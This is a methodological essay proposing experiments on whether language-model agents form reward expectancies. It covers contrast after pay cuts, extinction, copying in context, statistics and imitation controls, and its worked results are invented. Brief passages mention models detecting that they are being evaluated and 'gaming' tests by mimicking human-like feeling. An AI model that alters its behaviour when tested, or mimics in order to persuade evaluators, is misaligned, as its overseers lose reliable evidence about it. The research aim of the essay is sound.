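The index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimate changes in full proportion to it. For 5.6 and 6.0 checks, the index is about −0.03. The negative value means that effort moved away from the larger number. The same study presented identical numbers as coming from a reliable source, to see whether models gave them more weight than random ones.

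A similar but stricter control would have the message report that a different worker had earned 32 credits for the same task. This gives the agent a comparison in the right units, but the agent still has no history of earning that amount. If its expectancy is formed from its own rewards, there should again be no drop. A drop could come from the comparison itself or from the agent inferring that 32 credits were available.

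### Two cues in one context

The most informative control puts both reward histories in the same context. Each set of invoices comes from one of two clients, Birch or Cedar. The agent does twelve tasks for each client in mixed order, earning 32 credits per task from Birch and 4 from Cedar. Both clients then pay 4 per task. In half of the runs, the clients' names are swapped.

If the agent's expectancy is tied to the client, the agent should make fewer checks for Birch than for Cedar once Birch has made its first small payment. A general loss of effort should affect both clients equally. A large balance of credits or a record full of 32s should also affect both equally, since these are present whichever client's invoices the agent is checking. If the agent has a habit of working hard for Birch, it should make more checks for Birch than for Cedar.

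Animals can learn separate expectations in this way. In *Predictive and motivational factors influencing anticipatory contrast*, rats drank less of a malt drink when its flavouring signalled that something better would follow than when it signalled more of the same. Daniel describes an experiment in which the same mice received shifted and unshifted sucrose in different surroundings. The shifted mice showed a difference for only two minutes, and it came from a change in their behaviour in the unshifted setting. The experimenter should therefore check whether a gap in the agent's behaviour comes from fewer Birch checks or more Cedar checks.

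This test can't distinguish an expectation of future pay from a memory of past pay, because both would be the same amount here. The agent may compare Birch's payment with what Birch used to pay, without having predicted what Birch would pay next. For example, it might decide that a client who cuts rates deserves less care.

### An announced cut

An announcement can separate the effect of expecting a high payment from the effect of having earlier high payments in context. Before the first task, agents in both the high-to-low and low-to-low groups read that tasks 13 to 20 will pay 4 credits each. The high-to-low agents still earn 32 credits for each of the first twelve tasks and have those payments in their context, but they have no reason to expect 32 credits for the thirteenth.

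If an unmet expectation causes contrast, C should be close to zero in this version. If the cause is a memory of better pay, a large balance or a standard of comparison, C should be about as large as it is without the announcement. An agent that used the announcement should already have dropped to about six checks on task 13. If it still makes nine, it has ignored the announcement, and its later behaviour can't distinguish between these explanations.

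An announcement just before task 13 would itself be bad news to an agent that expected another 32 credits, so any drop below the controls due to an expectancy could begin on task 13, one task earlier than usual. A drop on that task would therefore not count against an expectancy, though it would if the agent had known from the start.

### Rises in reward and other changes

Any sudden change in reward might disrupt an agent's work, whether the reward rises or falls. The low-to-high group tests this. These agents should work less hard after the rise if change itself is disruptive, but if they have formed an expectancy, they should work at least as hard as before, and perhaps harder for a while than the high-to-high group.

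The low-to-high agents may at first make fewer checks than the high-to-high agents simply because they learn slowly. With the running average described earlier, the first payment of 32 raises their average from 4 to 11, so they would make about 7.5 checks instead of nine. A drop below the six checks they made before the payment rose would indicate disruption.

Cutting the reward can also change what the agent infers about its situation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes a model that had to predict whether people would buy a product. When the price was $8 instead of $5, the model treated competitors' prices and other background facts as different too, and its predicted demand at first rose with the price. An agent whose reward falls from 32 to 4 might likewise infer that the work has become less important or that the client disliked its answers.

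The instructions can tell every group that a fixed schedule determines the amounts, whatever the quality or importance of the work. Contrast should survive this explanation if it comes from an expectancy, but should shrink if it depends on what the agent infers from the smaller amount. Lin notes that stating background facts can make them too prominent, so it would be wise to run the experiment both with and without the statement.

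Another control could change the layout of the payment message at task 13 while keeping the amount the same. An agent that expects a certain reward should show no drop. Mármol Contreras and colleagues did something similar with rats. When they cut the reward from four pellets to one, the rats held the bar down longer on each press, which the researchers treat as a sign of frustration. When they changed the lights that tracked the rats' progress but kept the work and the reward the same, the presses did not get significantly longer.

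An agent that imitates descriptions of disappointed workers could pass all of these tests. Distinguishing imitation from expectancy requires other comparisons, such as asking a model to forecast how a different agent would behave.

### Would the agent pay to avoid the cut?

To test whether the shortfall is aversive, an experimenter could give the agent a chance to escape the place where its pay fell, as rats will work to do:

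1. From task 13, a new workspace name, Harbour, appears above every task. The high-to-low group first sees it when its pay falls. The low-to-low group sees it at the same point, with no change in pay.
2. After task 20, the agent reads that its remaining tasks will pay 4 credits each, in Harbour or in a new workspace called Meadow, and will be equally difficult.
3. Before each task, the agent can pay half a credit to move from Harbour to Meadow.

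An agent that wanted only to earn credits would never pay to move. If the high-to-low group pays more often than the low-to-low group, the cut has given Harbour a negative value that affects the agent's choices. Familiarity and current pay can't explain the difference, because both groups have seen the name equally often and earned the same amount under it. Some models may accept any offer, so other runs should start in Meadow and offer a move to Harbour at the same price.

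If the agent has a reward expectancy but no aversion to the downshift, it should make no extra payments to leave, provided it believes the statement about pay. Without that statement, it might move to Meadow to look for another 32 credits, as animals search for missing food. Running the experiment with and without the statement would show how much of the movement was a search for better pay.

The experimenter can vary the price to measure how strongly the agent wants to leave. Agents will sometimes pay more for an option they prefer. When Tagliabue and Dung charged 20 coins to enter the room about a model's favourite topics and 2 to enter the hostile one, Claude Opus 4 still read more letters in the favourite room, 6.0 on average against 4.0. Their models also made mistakes about money, which is a reason to show the price and the remaining pay with every offer and to check beforehand that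 the agent understands both.

The agent's willingness to pay to avoid Harbour would be better evidence of an aversive state than a gloomy message, because the agent would have to give something up. It still would not show whether the agent felt anything, and it could reflect a judgement that Harbour was a bad place to work, without any frustration.

### Why repeated runs are not separate subjects

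Running the same prompt a thousand times does not produce a thousand subjects because, as Lin points out, all the responses come from one set of weights with one training history. Repeated runs show how much a model's behaviour varies by chance under that prompt, but not how it would behave under a different one.

Marks and Vollberg's experiment illustrates the problem with treating repeated runs of a model as participants. They ran each model 30 times per condition, but when the models rated all the amounts together, the 30 runs produced only a few distinct sets of ratings. Wang and colleagues also treated each of their 200 runs as a simulated participant. They found that changing the planets' names and order made little difference to learning, but left other changes of wording for future work.

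Lin describes a study in which a small change, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", reversed many of a model's moral preferences. Contrast might likewise appear with invoices from Birch but not with a reworded version of the same task, and a thousand runs of the original prompt would not reveal the difference.

A simple formula shows why it is better to spread the runs out. Suppose an experimenter uses *k* different prompts and runs *n* matched pairs of agents with each, one from the high-to-low group and one from the low-to-low group. The standard error of the average contrast score is

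√(σ²ₚ / k + σ²ᵣ / kn)

where σₚ is how much the true score varies between prompts and σᵣ is how much it varies between pairs with the same prompt. Say these are 1 and 2 checks. With one prompt and 200 pairs, the standard error is about 1.01. With 20 prompts and ten pairs each, it is about 0.26, although the total number of runs is the same. Adding more runs of a single prompt could never bring it below 1.

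*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly advises researchers to base the sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, and to choose a small set of main comparisons in advance. If there is more than one main comparison, it advises correcting for the number of tests. Here the main comparison could be the average C over tasks 14 to 17, followed by the two-cue and announced-cut tests.

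The prompts should differ in more than a few words. Besides checking invoices, agents could test code or proofread translations, and the rewards could be 16 and 2 points instead of 32 and 4 credits. Names and option orders should vary independently of the group, so that no group has a more favourable version. The randomness setting should be the same for every group. Runs from different groups should alternate, in case the provider updates the model partway through.

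Each model needs its own results, because averaging a model that shows contrast with one that shows reversed contrast could give a score near zero that describes neither. For conclusions about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models, and several versions from one company may be too closely related to count as fully separate.

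## How would an extinction experiment be run, and how can copying be ruled out?

In an extinction experiment, the agent could check invoices as before, but choose a client before each task. One client, Cedar, always pays 8 credits. The other, Birch, pays 32 credits every time for some agents and on a random half of tasks for others. Birch then stops paying without notice, while the agent can still choose Cedar. Like the contrast protocol, this is a proposal, and the results in the worked examples are invented.

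Cedar gives the agent an alternative to Birch. If Birch were the only client, an agent might stay only because it had no better option. A steady source of reward can also keep a subject working, which is why Seitz and colleagues kept rewarding their pigeons for pecking at a fourth colour after the rewards for the other three had stopped.

When an agent should leave Birch also depends on how much Cedar pays. If Cedar pays 8 credits, the earlier change-detection calculation implies that the agent should leave after two unpaid tasks if Birch used to pay 95 per cent of the time, and after seven if Birch used to pay half the time. An agent that calculates this way should therefore show the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. An agent that copies its earlier choices might also persist, and most of the controls below address that possibility.

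### Matching tasks and matching rewards

An agent rewarded on half of its tasks cannot match an agent rewarded on every task in both the number of tasks and the number of rewards. After 24 tasks each, the first has earned 12 rewards and the second 24, so matching them at 12 rewards would mean giving the second agent only 12 tasks. In *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*, children trained until they had earned 20 rewards, so the number of training trials differed between reward schedules.

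Either difference could affect persistence. Extra tasks put more copies of the same choice into the context, and extra rewards leave a longer record of success. Two always-paid groups deal with one difference each:

| Group | Birch tasks before pay stops | Paid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half-paid | 24 | 12 |
| Always paid, same number of tasks | 24 | 24 |
| Always paid, same number of rewards | 12 | 12 |

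If the half-paid agents outlast both other groups, neither the number of tasks nor the number of rewards alone can explain the difference. But the last group would still read a shorter context. Sanderson and colleagues faced a similar problem with mice and compared a 10-second cue rewarded half the time with a 20-second cue rewarded every time. For agents, the equivalent would be to double the length of the last group's sets of invoices.

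### What to measure

The simplest measure is the number of unpaid Birch tasks the agent does before leaving. A single choice of Cedar could be a slip or a quick comparison, so leaving might be defined as choosing Cedar three times in a row. Some agents may never leave, so the experimenter could stop after 40 unpaid tasks and record "at least 40" for those agents.

An agent may also vary what it does before it leaves. It could resubmit an answer in another format, run more checks or look for a message from the client. Such variation suggests that the agent has registered the missing payment, while exact repetition doesn't show whether it has. A lack of variation is hard to interpret in a small model. When Santana and Vico gave an agent a broken tool, it almost never tried to work around the problem, and they suspected that it wasn't sophisticated enough to do so.

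A third measure is the agent's forecast of the reward for the next Birch task. This bears directly on whether the agent represents a particular coming reward, but asking for a forecast can affect later forecasts. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) ran small models through long series of tool calls, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, gave unprompted confidence ratings that fell step by step in some runs. A model might produce such a series partly by continuing the downward pattern in its own earlier numbers. The software should therefore copy the context, ask for the forecast in the copy, and then discard the copy.

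The most sensitive measure is the model's probability of choosing Birch. An agent could choose Birch ten times in a row while this probability fell from 99 to 60 per cent. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the experimenter can run the model many times on the same context and count how often it chooses Birch.

### Failed actions that become likelier

After an agent has chosen Birch 24 times, its context contains that choice in the same position each time. Language models tend to continue repeated patterns, so this record makes the agent more likely to choose Birch again, whatever reward Birch gave.

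Esmail Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026) measured how strong this tendency can be. It is the source of the earlier finding that recording a failed call makes a model more likely to write it again. Gumaan tested six chat models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding contacts and sending messages. He made each failing call by altering a correct one, for example by misspelling the tool's name, so that all the models faced the same kinds of mistake. He then compared the probability of the failing call before any attempt was on record with its probability once the call and its error message were in the context.

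After the failure, the failed call's share of the probability among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones) rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. It rose in all six models, to between 0.25 and 0.88. When the models wrote their most likely call, it matched the failed one exactly on 19 per cent of items, compared with none before the failure. Two of the models never produced an exact match.

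### Separating copying from meaning

A recorded failure adds both the words of the call and the news that it failed. Gumaan separated their effects with a third context, in which a neutral message acknowledged the call without reporting how it went. If *a* is the call and *C* is the context before it, then

change in ln p(a) = copying term + meaning term

copying term = ln p(a | C, a, neutral message) − ln p(a | C)

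meaning term = ln p(a | C, a, failure message) − ln p(a | C, a, neutral message)

The copying term compares a context that contains the call with one that does not, neither of which includes a result. The meaning term compares two contexts that both contain the call and differ only in the message. For the largest model, the copying term was 11.67 and the meaning term 2.24, a total of 13.91. Copying accounts for 84 per cent of that total and 83 per cent of the effect across the whole study.

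If a model responded well to being told that a call had failed, the meaning term would be negative. On the office tasks it was slightly positive, perhaps because the error message named the tool again. In a second set of tests, on repairing short programs, the meaning term was slightly negative, but the copying effect was far larger.

The neutral message might have sounded like mild approval, so Gumaan repeated the calculation with a message reporting success. He also tried padding the neutral message to the length of the error. Neither change altered the conclusion. When the context recorded the failure of a different wrong call, most of the rise in the original call disappeared, so failure in general was not enough to cause the rise.

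Recording the same failure twice raised the log-probability of the call by another 3.3, and recording it three times raised it by 4.0 in all. In extinction, each unrewarded choice of Birch could similarly make the model more likely to choose Birch again, though by less each time. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the probability of repeating them, so an instruction would not remove the problem.

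### What small models can show about large ones

Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, choose its own actions in 24 tasks. Exact repeats of an earlier failure made up 31 per cent of its failed actions. When the software deleted each failed attempt before the next one, the figure rose to 80 per cent.

The apparent conflict with the main result arises because the two tests involved different kinds of mistake. In the main test, Gumaan supplied calls that the models had been unlikely to write. In the free-running test, the model's mistakes were its own likeliest choices. Deleting the record returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake, and because the software always took the likeliest output, the model repeated it. A record of failure can therefore make an unlikely action more likely and an already likely action less so. An agent that has chosen Birch 24 times is closer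 to the model in the free-running test.

In a related test, a larger model used its record to avoid repeating tool calls. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B and either kept or removed the most recent completed tool call and its result. The model repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record present and 48.8 per cent with it removed. These calls had returned results the model could read, so it had less reason to try again than an agent that still expects a reward.

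Gumaan found that larger models copied less than smaller ones in the same family. On a line fitted to all six models, the effect disappears at about 38 billion parameters. That estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model is left out at a time, and Gumaan reports it mainly to warn against relying on it.

Even very large models can still be influenced by their own earlier answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters made more mistakes when the record contained more errors, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. The experiment measured accuracy rather than repetition, but it suggests that whether a model reasons before answering could matter as much as its size.

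The work on the small models shows that copying can outweigh the effect of a failure message, and it provides a way to measure this. An experimenter should not apply the 83 per cent figure to a commercial agent, and would have to calculate both terms for the model and settings used in the extinction test.

### Identical actions with different outcomes

The same split works for a whole history of payments. The experimenter gives copies of one model assigned histories in which the agent chooses Birch for all 29 tasks. Two of the histories differ only in the payments for the first 24 tasks. Birch pays every time in one and half the time in the other, then pays nothing for the last five tasks in both. In a third history, a neutral message such as "task recorded" follows every task.

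Let L be the log-odds of choosing Birch, ln[p(Birch) / p(Cedar)]. If copying depends only on the choices in the record, it adds the same amount to L in each history and cancels when one is subtracted from another:

L(half-paid) − L(always paid) = meaning(half-paid) − meaning(always paid)

Suppose L is 1.4 after the half-paid history (an 80 per cent chance of choosing Birch) and −0.9 after the always-paid one (a 29 per cent chance). The difference of 2.3 means that the odds of staying with Birch are about ten times as high after the half-paid history. The number of times Birch appears cannot explain this difference. If L is 0.6 after the neutral history, a long record of choosing Birch is compatible with a 65 per cent chance of staying even without any payments.

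There is evidence that large models respond to outcomes when the recorded action is the same. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They independently varied whether the message about the change reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. When the change was missing from the database, the task completion rate was 45 per cent after a true report of failure and 28 per cent after a false report of success. When the change was present, the rate was 49 per cent after a true report of success and 38 per cent after a false report of failure.

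Copying the action cannot explain these differences. But the study measured completed tasks rather than repeated actions, and only its failure message stated that no data had changed, so the messages differed in more than their verdicts. In an extinction test, the messages could differ only in the number of credits.

The choice of replacement payments can also change the result. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) edited past rewards in records of choices while leaving the choices unchanged. In a model with a known decision rule, swapping in rewards from elsewhere had about twice the effect of setting every reward to 50. Deleting the rewards changed one neural network's predictions even when rewards had played no part in the original choices. The main comparison should therefore use payments that Birch's schedule could have produced, with blank or neutral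 messages as a separate condition.

### A kind of copying that does not cancel

The subtraction fails if a model copies sequences instead of single choices. During training, the half-paid history has 12 places where "0 credits" comes just before another choice of Birch. In the always-paid history, "0 credits" first appears when the payments stop. A model that finds the previous occurrence of the current text and repeats what came next would therefore choose Birch more readily after the half-paid history. This would match the partial-reinforcement extinction effect, even though the model didn't represent any future payment.

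Copying is a serious possibility because language models contain components called induction heads, which match earlier text and copy what followed it. This process resembles the one in Capaldi's theory, except that a string of text takes the place of the animal's memory of failure.

Changing the wording when payments stop would help to test for copying. The messages could read "0 credits" during training and "this task was unpaid" afterwards. An expectancy should survive the change because the meaning is the same, but a process that matches exact text should weaken. A model might still match sentences by meaning. In that case the forecasts become important, because a habit of choosing Birch after a failure doesn't require any particular forecast of what Birch will pay.

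### Assigned and self-produced histories

An agent may react differently to a history it did not write. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models were more certain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. The difference was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in models of about 70 billion. When asked, Llama 3.1 70B could often detect that it had not written the opening of its answer.

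A large model might therefore choose more randomly after an unfamiliar history, which would look like faster extinction. G. and Lindsey used simple chat prompts and did not test agents that read tool results between their own messages, so the size of this problem is unknown.

The experimenter can reduce it by taking the assigned histories from real runs of the same model and changing only the payment lines. The experimenter must also remove any written reasoning, because the agent may have commented on payments that are no longer there. If an assigned history matched a self-produced one word for word, a model with fixed weights would receive the same input and could not react differently to the two.

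Assigned histories can show that the rewards caused a difference, but the experiment should still include agents that make all their own choices, to test whether the difference also occurs in ordinary use. Their histories are more natural, although agents rewarded half the time may write different things from those rewarded every time, and this text then affects what they do next. There is no simple correction for this. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced single earlier replies with neutral text and found that this could help, harm or make no difference, and that the effect did not depend in any simple way on how recent the reply was.

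### New labels and summaries

Giving the clients new codes for every task can also limit copying. Birch might be K7 on one task and R4 on the next, and the agent has to answer with the code, so staying with Birch requires a different answer each time. The order of the clients should also vary at random. The codes prevent the agent from copying its last answer, but the name Birch still recurs in the record, so the agent could still follow a habit of picking Birch.

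A statistical model can estimate that habit. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a fitted bias, *b*, towards or away from the previous action, separate from how much the action is worth. For the two clients, this gives

L = β(V<sub>Birch</sub> − V<sub>Cedar</sub>) ± b

where V is the value of each client, β is how strongly values affect choices, and the sign is positive if the agent chose Birch last time and negative if it chose Cedar. In a plain extinction run, the last choice is almost always Birch until the agent leaves, so the formula can't separate a high *b* from a high value. The software should occasionally offer only Cedar. At the next free choice, the previous action is Cedar but Birch's payment record is the same as before.

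The experimenter could also replace the record with a summary, such as "You have done 24 tasks for Birch, and 12 of them paid 32 credits." When Gumaan replaced the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong, the rise shrank by 76 per cent.

But replacing the history with a summary can itself change the agent's behaviour. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B summarise its own history, the share of tasks in which it repeated a call and got the same result rose from 29 to 57 per cent. Summaries that listed the earlier calls did little better. An agent's own summary may also be wrong. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken rule can influence later actions and then reappear in new summaries of them. Software should therefore write the summaries from a fixed template in which only the numbers vary.

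If half-paid agents still persist longer after reading a summary, the order of the text cannot be the cause. Change detection still could be, because the summary states the rate of payment. If the difference disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may have needed to see the sequence or may give little weight to a stated rate.

### Changing the order of the payments

An experimenter could test Capaldi's prediction about the order of rewards with three histories, each with 24 Birch tasks and 12 payments. The software offers only Birch during these tasks, because a sensible agent with an alternative would not continue through a long unpaid run. The software then makes Cedar available too and stops paying for Birch.

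| Order of payments | Copying | Change detection | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Same persistence in all three | Leaves after about 7 unpaid tasks | Stays longest |
| Unpaid and paid in turn | Same | Leaves after about 4 | Leaves sooner, because it could foresee the unpaid tasks |
| 12 unpaid, then 12 paid | Same | Leaves after about 2, but may return | Leaves sooner, because the failures came before it expected payment |

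The middle figure, four, assumes that payments are 95 per cent reliable when they are due. Training ends with a payment, so none is due on the first task afterwards, and the agent learns nothing from going unpaid. The same is true of the third task. Payments are due on the second and fourth, so the agent sees its second missed payment on the fourth task. This prediction applies only if the agent has learned the pattern, which its forecasts would show.

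A model that only copies its earlier choices should behave the same after every history, because those choices are the same in each one. The same is true of a model that matches only the last payment message, since another choice of Birch follows every unpaid task during training. A model that matches longer stretches of text could behave differently between histories, so the experimenter should repeat the test with reworded messages.

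Random orders vary in how often an unrewarded trial comes just before a rewarded one, so reports should list the exact schedule. *Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)* lists the schedule for rats that ran twice a day, with an unrewarded run before a rewarded one on four of the ten days.

If the agents persisted longest after the random order, that would count against simple copying. It would not show that missing payments frustrated them, because change detection and frustration predict similar results in this test.

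### A double runway for agents

The double runway can separate frustration from change detection. In an agent version, each round consists of two tasks:

1. The first task pays 32 credits on a random half of rounds for one group. For the other group, it never pays.
2. The second task always pays 4 credits, and the agent can run up to twelve optional checks, at the same small cost as in the contrast experiment.
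3. The experimenter compares the groups' checks on the second task, using only rounds in which the first task went unpaid.

The group that is never rewarded for the first task serves the same purpose as Wagner's control group of rats, so any difference between it and the previously rewarded group must come from the earlier rounds.

An agent that only calculated its earnings would run six checks in both groups, as in the contrast experiment. Change detection predicts the same, because a missing payment for the first task is no reason to doubt payment for the second. Copying would keep each group near its usual number of checks. If missing payments affect agents as they affect rats, the sometimes-paid group should run more checks after an unpaid first task than the never-paid group.

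A graded version could pay 0, 16 or 32 credits for the first task. Bower's results with rats suggest that effort on the second task should rise as the first payment shrinks.

Caution is a simpler explanation for extra checks. An agent that usually gets paid might take a missing payment as a sign that it made a mistake, and work more carefully. The software should confirm that the first answer was correct before it reports the payment, and the instructions should mention the fixed payment schedule, as in the contrast experiment. If the extra checks disappear with these changes, they probably came from caution.

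The experimenter also has to predict in advance whether checks will increase or decrease. A missing reward makes rats run faster in the double runway, but a reduced reward makes them drink less in the contrast test. Without a prediction, either change could be interpreted as frustration afterwards. Even a predicted increase could come from surprise rather than frustration, as it might in rats.

### No time passes between turns

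Spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished response after a delay, has no direct counterpart in these experiments, because an agent with fixed weights and no external memory does not change between turns. If an experimenter saved the context after extinction and reopened it a month later, the model would receive the same text and give the same probabilities as it would have without the delay, provided that its developer had not updated it and the prompt did not include the date.

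Filler text can reproduce some effects of a delay, but not the forgetting that happens while an animal waits. Several thousand words of unrelated work between the unrewarded tasks and a later test might make the model rely less on those tasks. This may work better on weaker models. Sinha and colleagues found that long histories reduced accuracy in smaller models even when the histories contained no errors, but that the largest models were almost perfect after 100 turns.

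Telling the agent that 30 days have passed would be a different test. The agent could reasonably conclude that Birch might be giving rewards again and go back to check. That would reveal something about its reasoning, but it could happen even if what the agent learned during extinction had not weakened.

An agent that returned to Birch after filler might only have become less consistent. Including a third client, Alder, that has never paid would test this. If the agent's choices of Alder rose as much as its choices of Birch, the filler would have made it choose more randomly. If only choices of Birch rose, the filler would have made the agent rely less on the recent unpaid tasks and more on the earlier paid ones, since both are still in its context.

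## Which results would imitation of human reactions explain?

Even if an agent shows contrast, and the result survives the two-client test, the announced cut and the controls for copied text, the agent might still be imitating people in its training text. Novels, news reports and forums describe many workers who lose motivation after a pay cut, and a model trained on them could run fewer checks because a disappointed worker would. According to the imitation hypothesis, the agent only reproduces how people, or the subjects of published experiments, respond to a lost reward.

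Training text could produce contrast by leading a model to play a disappointed character, or to recognise the experiment and supply the textbook result. The downshift experiment proposed earlier makes recognition easy, because its 32 and 4 credits match the 32 and 4 per cent sucrose in the standard test on rats. Neither route requires the model to repeat anyone's wording, so an unfamiliar task doesn't rule out imitation. A capable model can work out how a disappointed bookkeeper would treat the next invoice even if nobody has written about one.

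### Gaming, role-play and mimicry

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a closely related difficulty, the gaming problem, in an essay on AI sentience carried by York University's news site (YFile, 2023). A system games a test when it uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it can feel, whether or not it intends to deceive them. They compare this with a robot patient, built at Imperial College London to train doctors, that makes pained faces. The robot only has to register pressure and produce an expression modelled on a human one, so its expression is not evidence of pain.

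Andrews and Birch think the problem also affects behavioural tests, including tests of whether an animal avoids a place where something bad happened. The proposed test of whether an agent would pay to leave Harbour is of this kind. Octopuses, crabs and Crespi's rats don't raise the problem, because they have not learned from human text.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model plays a part by continuing a conversation in a way that fits the character so far, drawing on the many characters and plots in its training text. The right prompt can bring out a rejected lover or a rogue AI. A worker whose client has cut the rate by seven-eighths is an equally familiar character. Shanahan and colleagues say that it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice of the model's own underneath these parts.

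Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* draws a more cautious conclusion. A mimic has some feature because of how an observer will interpret it. The viceroy butterfly's wings, for example, deter predators because they look like those of the toxic monarch. Someone who knows this can't infer from its wings that a viceroy is toxic, though it still might be. Similarly, knowing that a chatbot learned to mimic human text removes one reason to think it is conscious, but doesn't show that it isn't.

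Schwitzgebel adds that the argument weakens as training moves away from matching human text and towards success at tasks. AlphaGo, which became an expert at the board game Go by playing against itself, is not a mimic. This matters for agents because developers now train them heavily to complete tasks. The argument also suggests that a gloomy sentence after a pay cut is weaker evidence than a fall in optional checks. A model can learn how to write the sentence from human text, which contains little about how many times people check an invoice.

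### Six tests

These arguments show that imitation is plausible, but they don't show that it explains any particular result. The tests below are meant to check whether it does. Each needs the same control groups as the downshift experiment.

| Test | Imitation predicts | An expectancy predicts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts by the same model | The agent behaves as it forecasts that others would | The agent may depart from its forecasts | New prompts |
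| Rewards marked by invented symbols | Contrast weakens, if familiar words about pay trigger it | Contrast depends on what the symbols are worth | New prompts |
| A disguised procedure | Contrast weakens, if the model was recalling the result | Contrast stays the same | New prompts |
| Playing someone who never minds a loss | Contrast disappears | The expected reward stays the same, and contrast may too | New prompts |
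| Detailed numerical patterns | A drop of roughly typical size | The drop follows each agent's own shortfall | Many runs |
| Training without descriptions of disappointment | No contrast | Contrast can still appear | A new model |

An experimenter could add the first four controls to a downshift experiment with little more than the extra runs. No full contrast experiment has been done on a language model, so it seems nobody has yet applied any of the six controls to contrast. Researchers may have used similar controls to study other reactions.

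### Forecasting what someone else would do

The forecast test has a precedent in social psychology. In the 1950s, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task more highly than those who got $20. According to Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people who had misled someone for a dollar felt uncomfortable because they had no good excuse, and they relieved the discomfort by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

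In 1967 Daryl Bem argued that the discomfort might not be needed to explain the results. *Interpersonal Simulation of an Attribution Experiment* (Hooper and Weiner, 1972) summarises his method, in which each observer heard a recording of one person in a dissonance experiment and predicted that person's response. The observers' predictions matched the original results, though the observers had no discomfort of their own to relieve. Bem reasoned that if observers could infer a participant's response from a recording, the participants could have inferred their own attitudes in the same way.

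An experimenter could do the same with an agent. Fresh copies of the model would read a record showing that another subject received twelve payments of 32 credits and then one of 4, and would forecast how many checks that subject will run next. The experimenter would tell some copies that the subject is a person and others that it is an AI agent. If the subject were a rat, the copies could forecast whether it would drink more or less than a control.

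In the earlier worked example, agents made 4.1 checks on task 14 and the control group made 6.0. If the model forecasts about four checks for a human bookkeeper, what it learned about people is enough to produce the result. That doesn't prove the agent relied on this learning, because an agent with a reward expectancy could also predict others well. It would be more informative if the model forecast that a person, a rat and another agent would all adjust gradually without falling below the controls, but its own checks dropped to 4.1. That would show the agent isn't simply copying the behavior it predicts in others.

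A model might also have learned patterns of behaviour that it can't describe when asked. To test for this, some copies of the model could continue a human bookkeeper's work log instead of answering a question about it. If the fictional bookkeeper cuts back in just the way the agent does, imitation remains a good explanation, whatever the model predicted when asked directly.

Later studies of Bem's method suggest that the wording of the question strongly affects the answer. Wegner and Finstuen (1977), in *Observers' Focus of Attention in the Simulation of Self-Perception*, found that observers who focused on the actor expected actors who were paid more to have less favourable attitudes, as in the dissonance experiments. Observers encouraged to empathise focused on the actor's situation and expected the opposite. So "What will this worker do?" and "Imagine you are this worker" could produce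 different forecasts from the same model, and the experiment should include both.

Observers can also reach the right answer through a different process from the participants. In a 1978 thesis, John Sivacek proposed that observers treat a large payment as a sign that the request was objectionable. When observers learned that chance had determined the payment, they reproduced the effect much more weakly. A model forecasting the behaviour of an underpaid bookkeeper might similarly treat the low pay as a sign that the client disliked the work. The forecasting models should therefore receive the same statement as the agents, that a fixed schedule sets the amounts. If this statement removed contrast from the forecasts but not from the agents' behaviour, the contrast in each would have a different cause.

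### Invented symbols and disguised experiments

When an agent reads "4 credits", it may imitate what people have written about small payments. To avoid this, the experimenter could pay the agent in invented tokens called vorns and pells. Before the first task, the agent makes ten exchanges in which a vorn buys 32 credits and a pell buys 4. It then earns a vorn for each of the first twelve tasks and a pell for each task after that. A control group gets the same sequence of tokens but has learned that both kinds buy 4 credits. The experimenter swaps the two names in half of the runs.

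After the exchanges, the payment messages in the two groups match word for word. If effort drops only in the group for which vorns were worth more, the token names, the switch between them, and reactions to familiar words about pay can't explain the drop. But the model could still be converting a pell into 4 credits and then imitating a disappointed worker.

A model could also reproduce the published result by recalling it, and disguising the procedure would make this less likely. The amounts could be 27 and 6 instead of 32 and 4, and the payments could appear among other entries in an ordinary work log. Jhaveri and colleagues cite evidence that language models often detect when someone is evaluating them, so the experimenter should check whether the disguise has worked. After each run, the experimenter could use a copy of the context to ask the model whether the session resembles any known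 experiment and what result it would expect, then discard the copy.

If the average contrast score were 1.4 checks with prompts that most copies recognise and 0.1 with prompts that few recognise, recall would be the most likely explanation. A score of 1.4 with both kinds of prompt would count against recall but not against role-play, because a model playing a character could act disappointed even in an unfamiliar experiment. The absence of contrast wouldn't rule out recall, because the literature also describes goldfish and toads that adjust without falling below the controls, and a model might reproduce that result.

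The experimenter could also describe the experiment openly but give the agent an invented summary in which subjects work harder after a reward cut. An agent that imitates reported results should then work harder too. If its effort fell anyway, recall of published results would be a poor explanation. A rise in effort would be only weak evidence of imitation, because an agent with a reward expectancy might also follow the summary.

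### A character who never minds a loss

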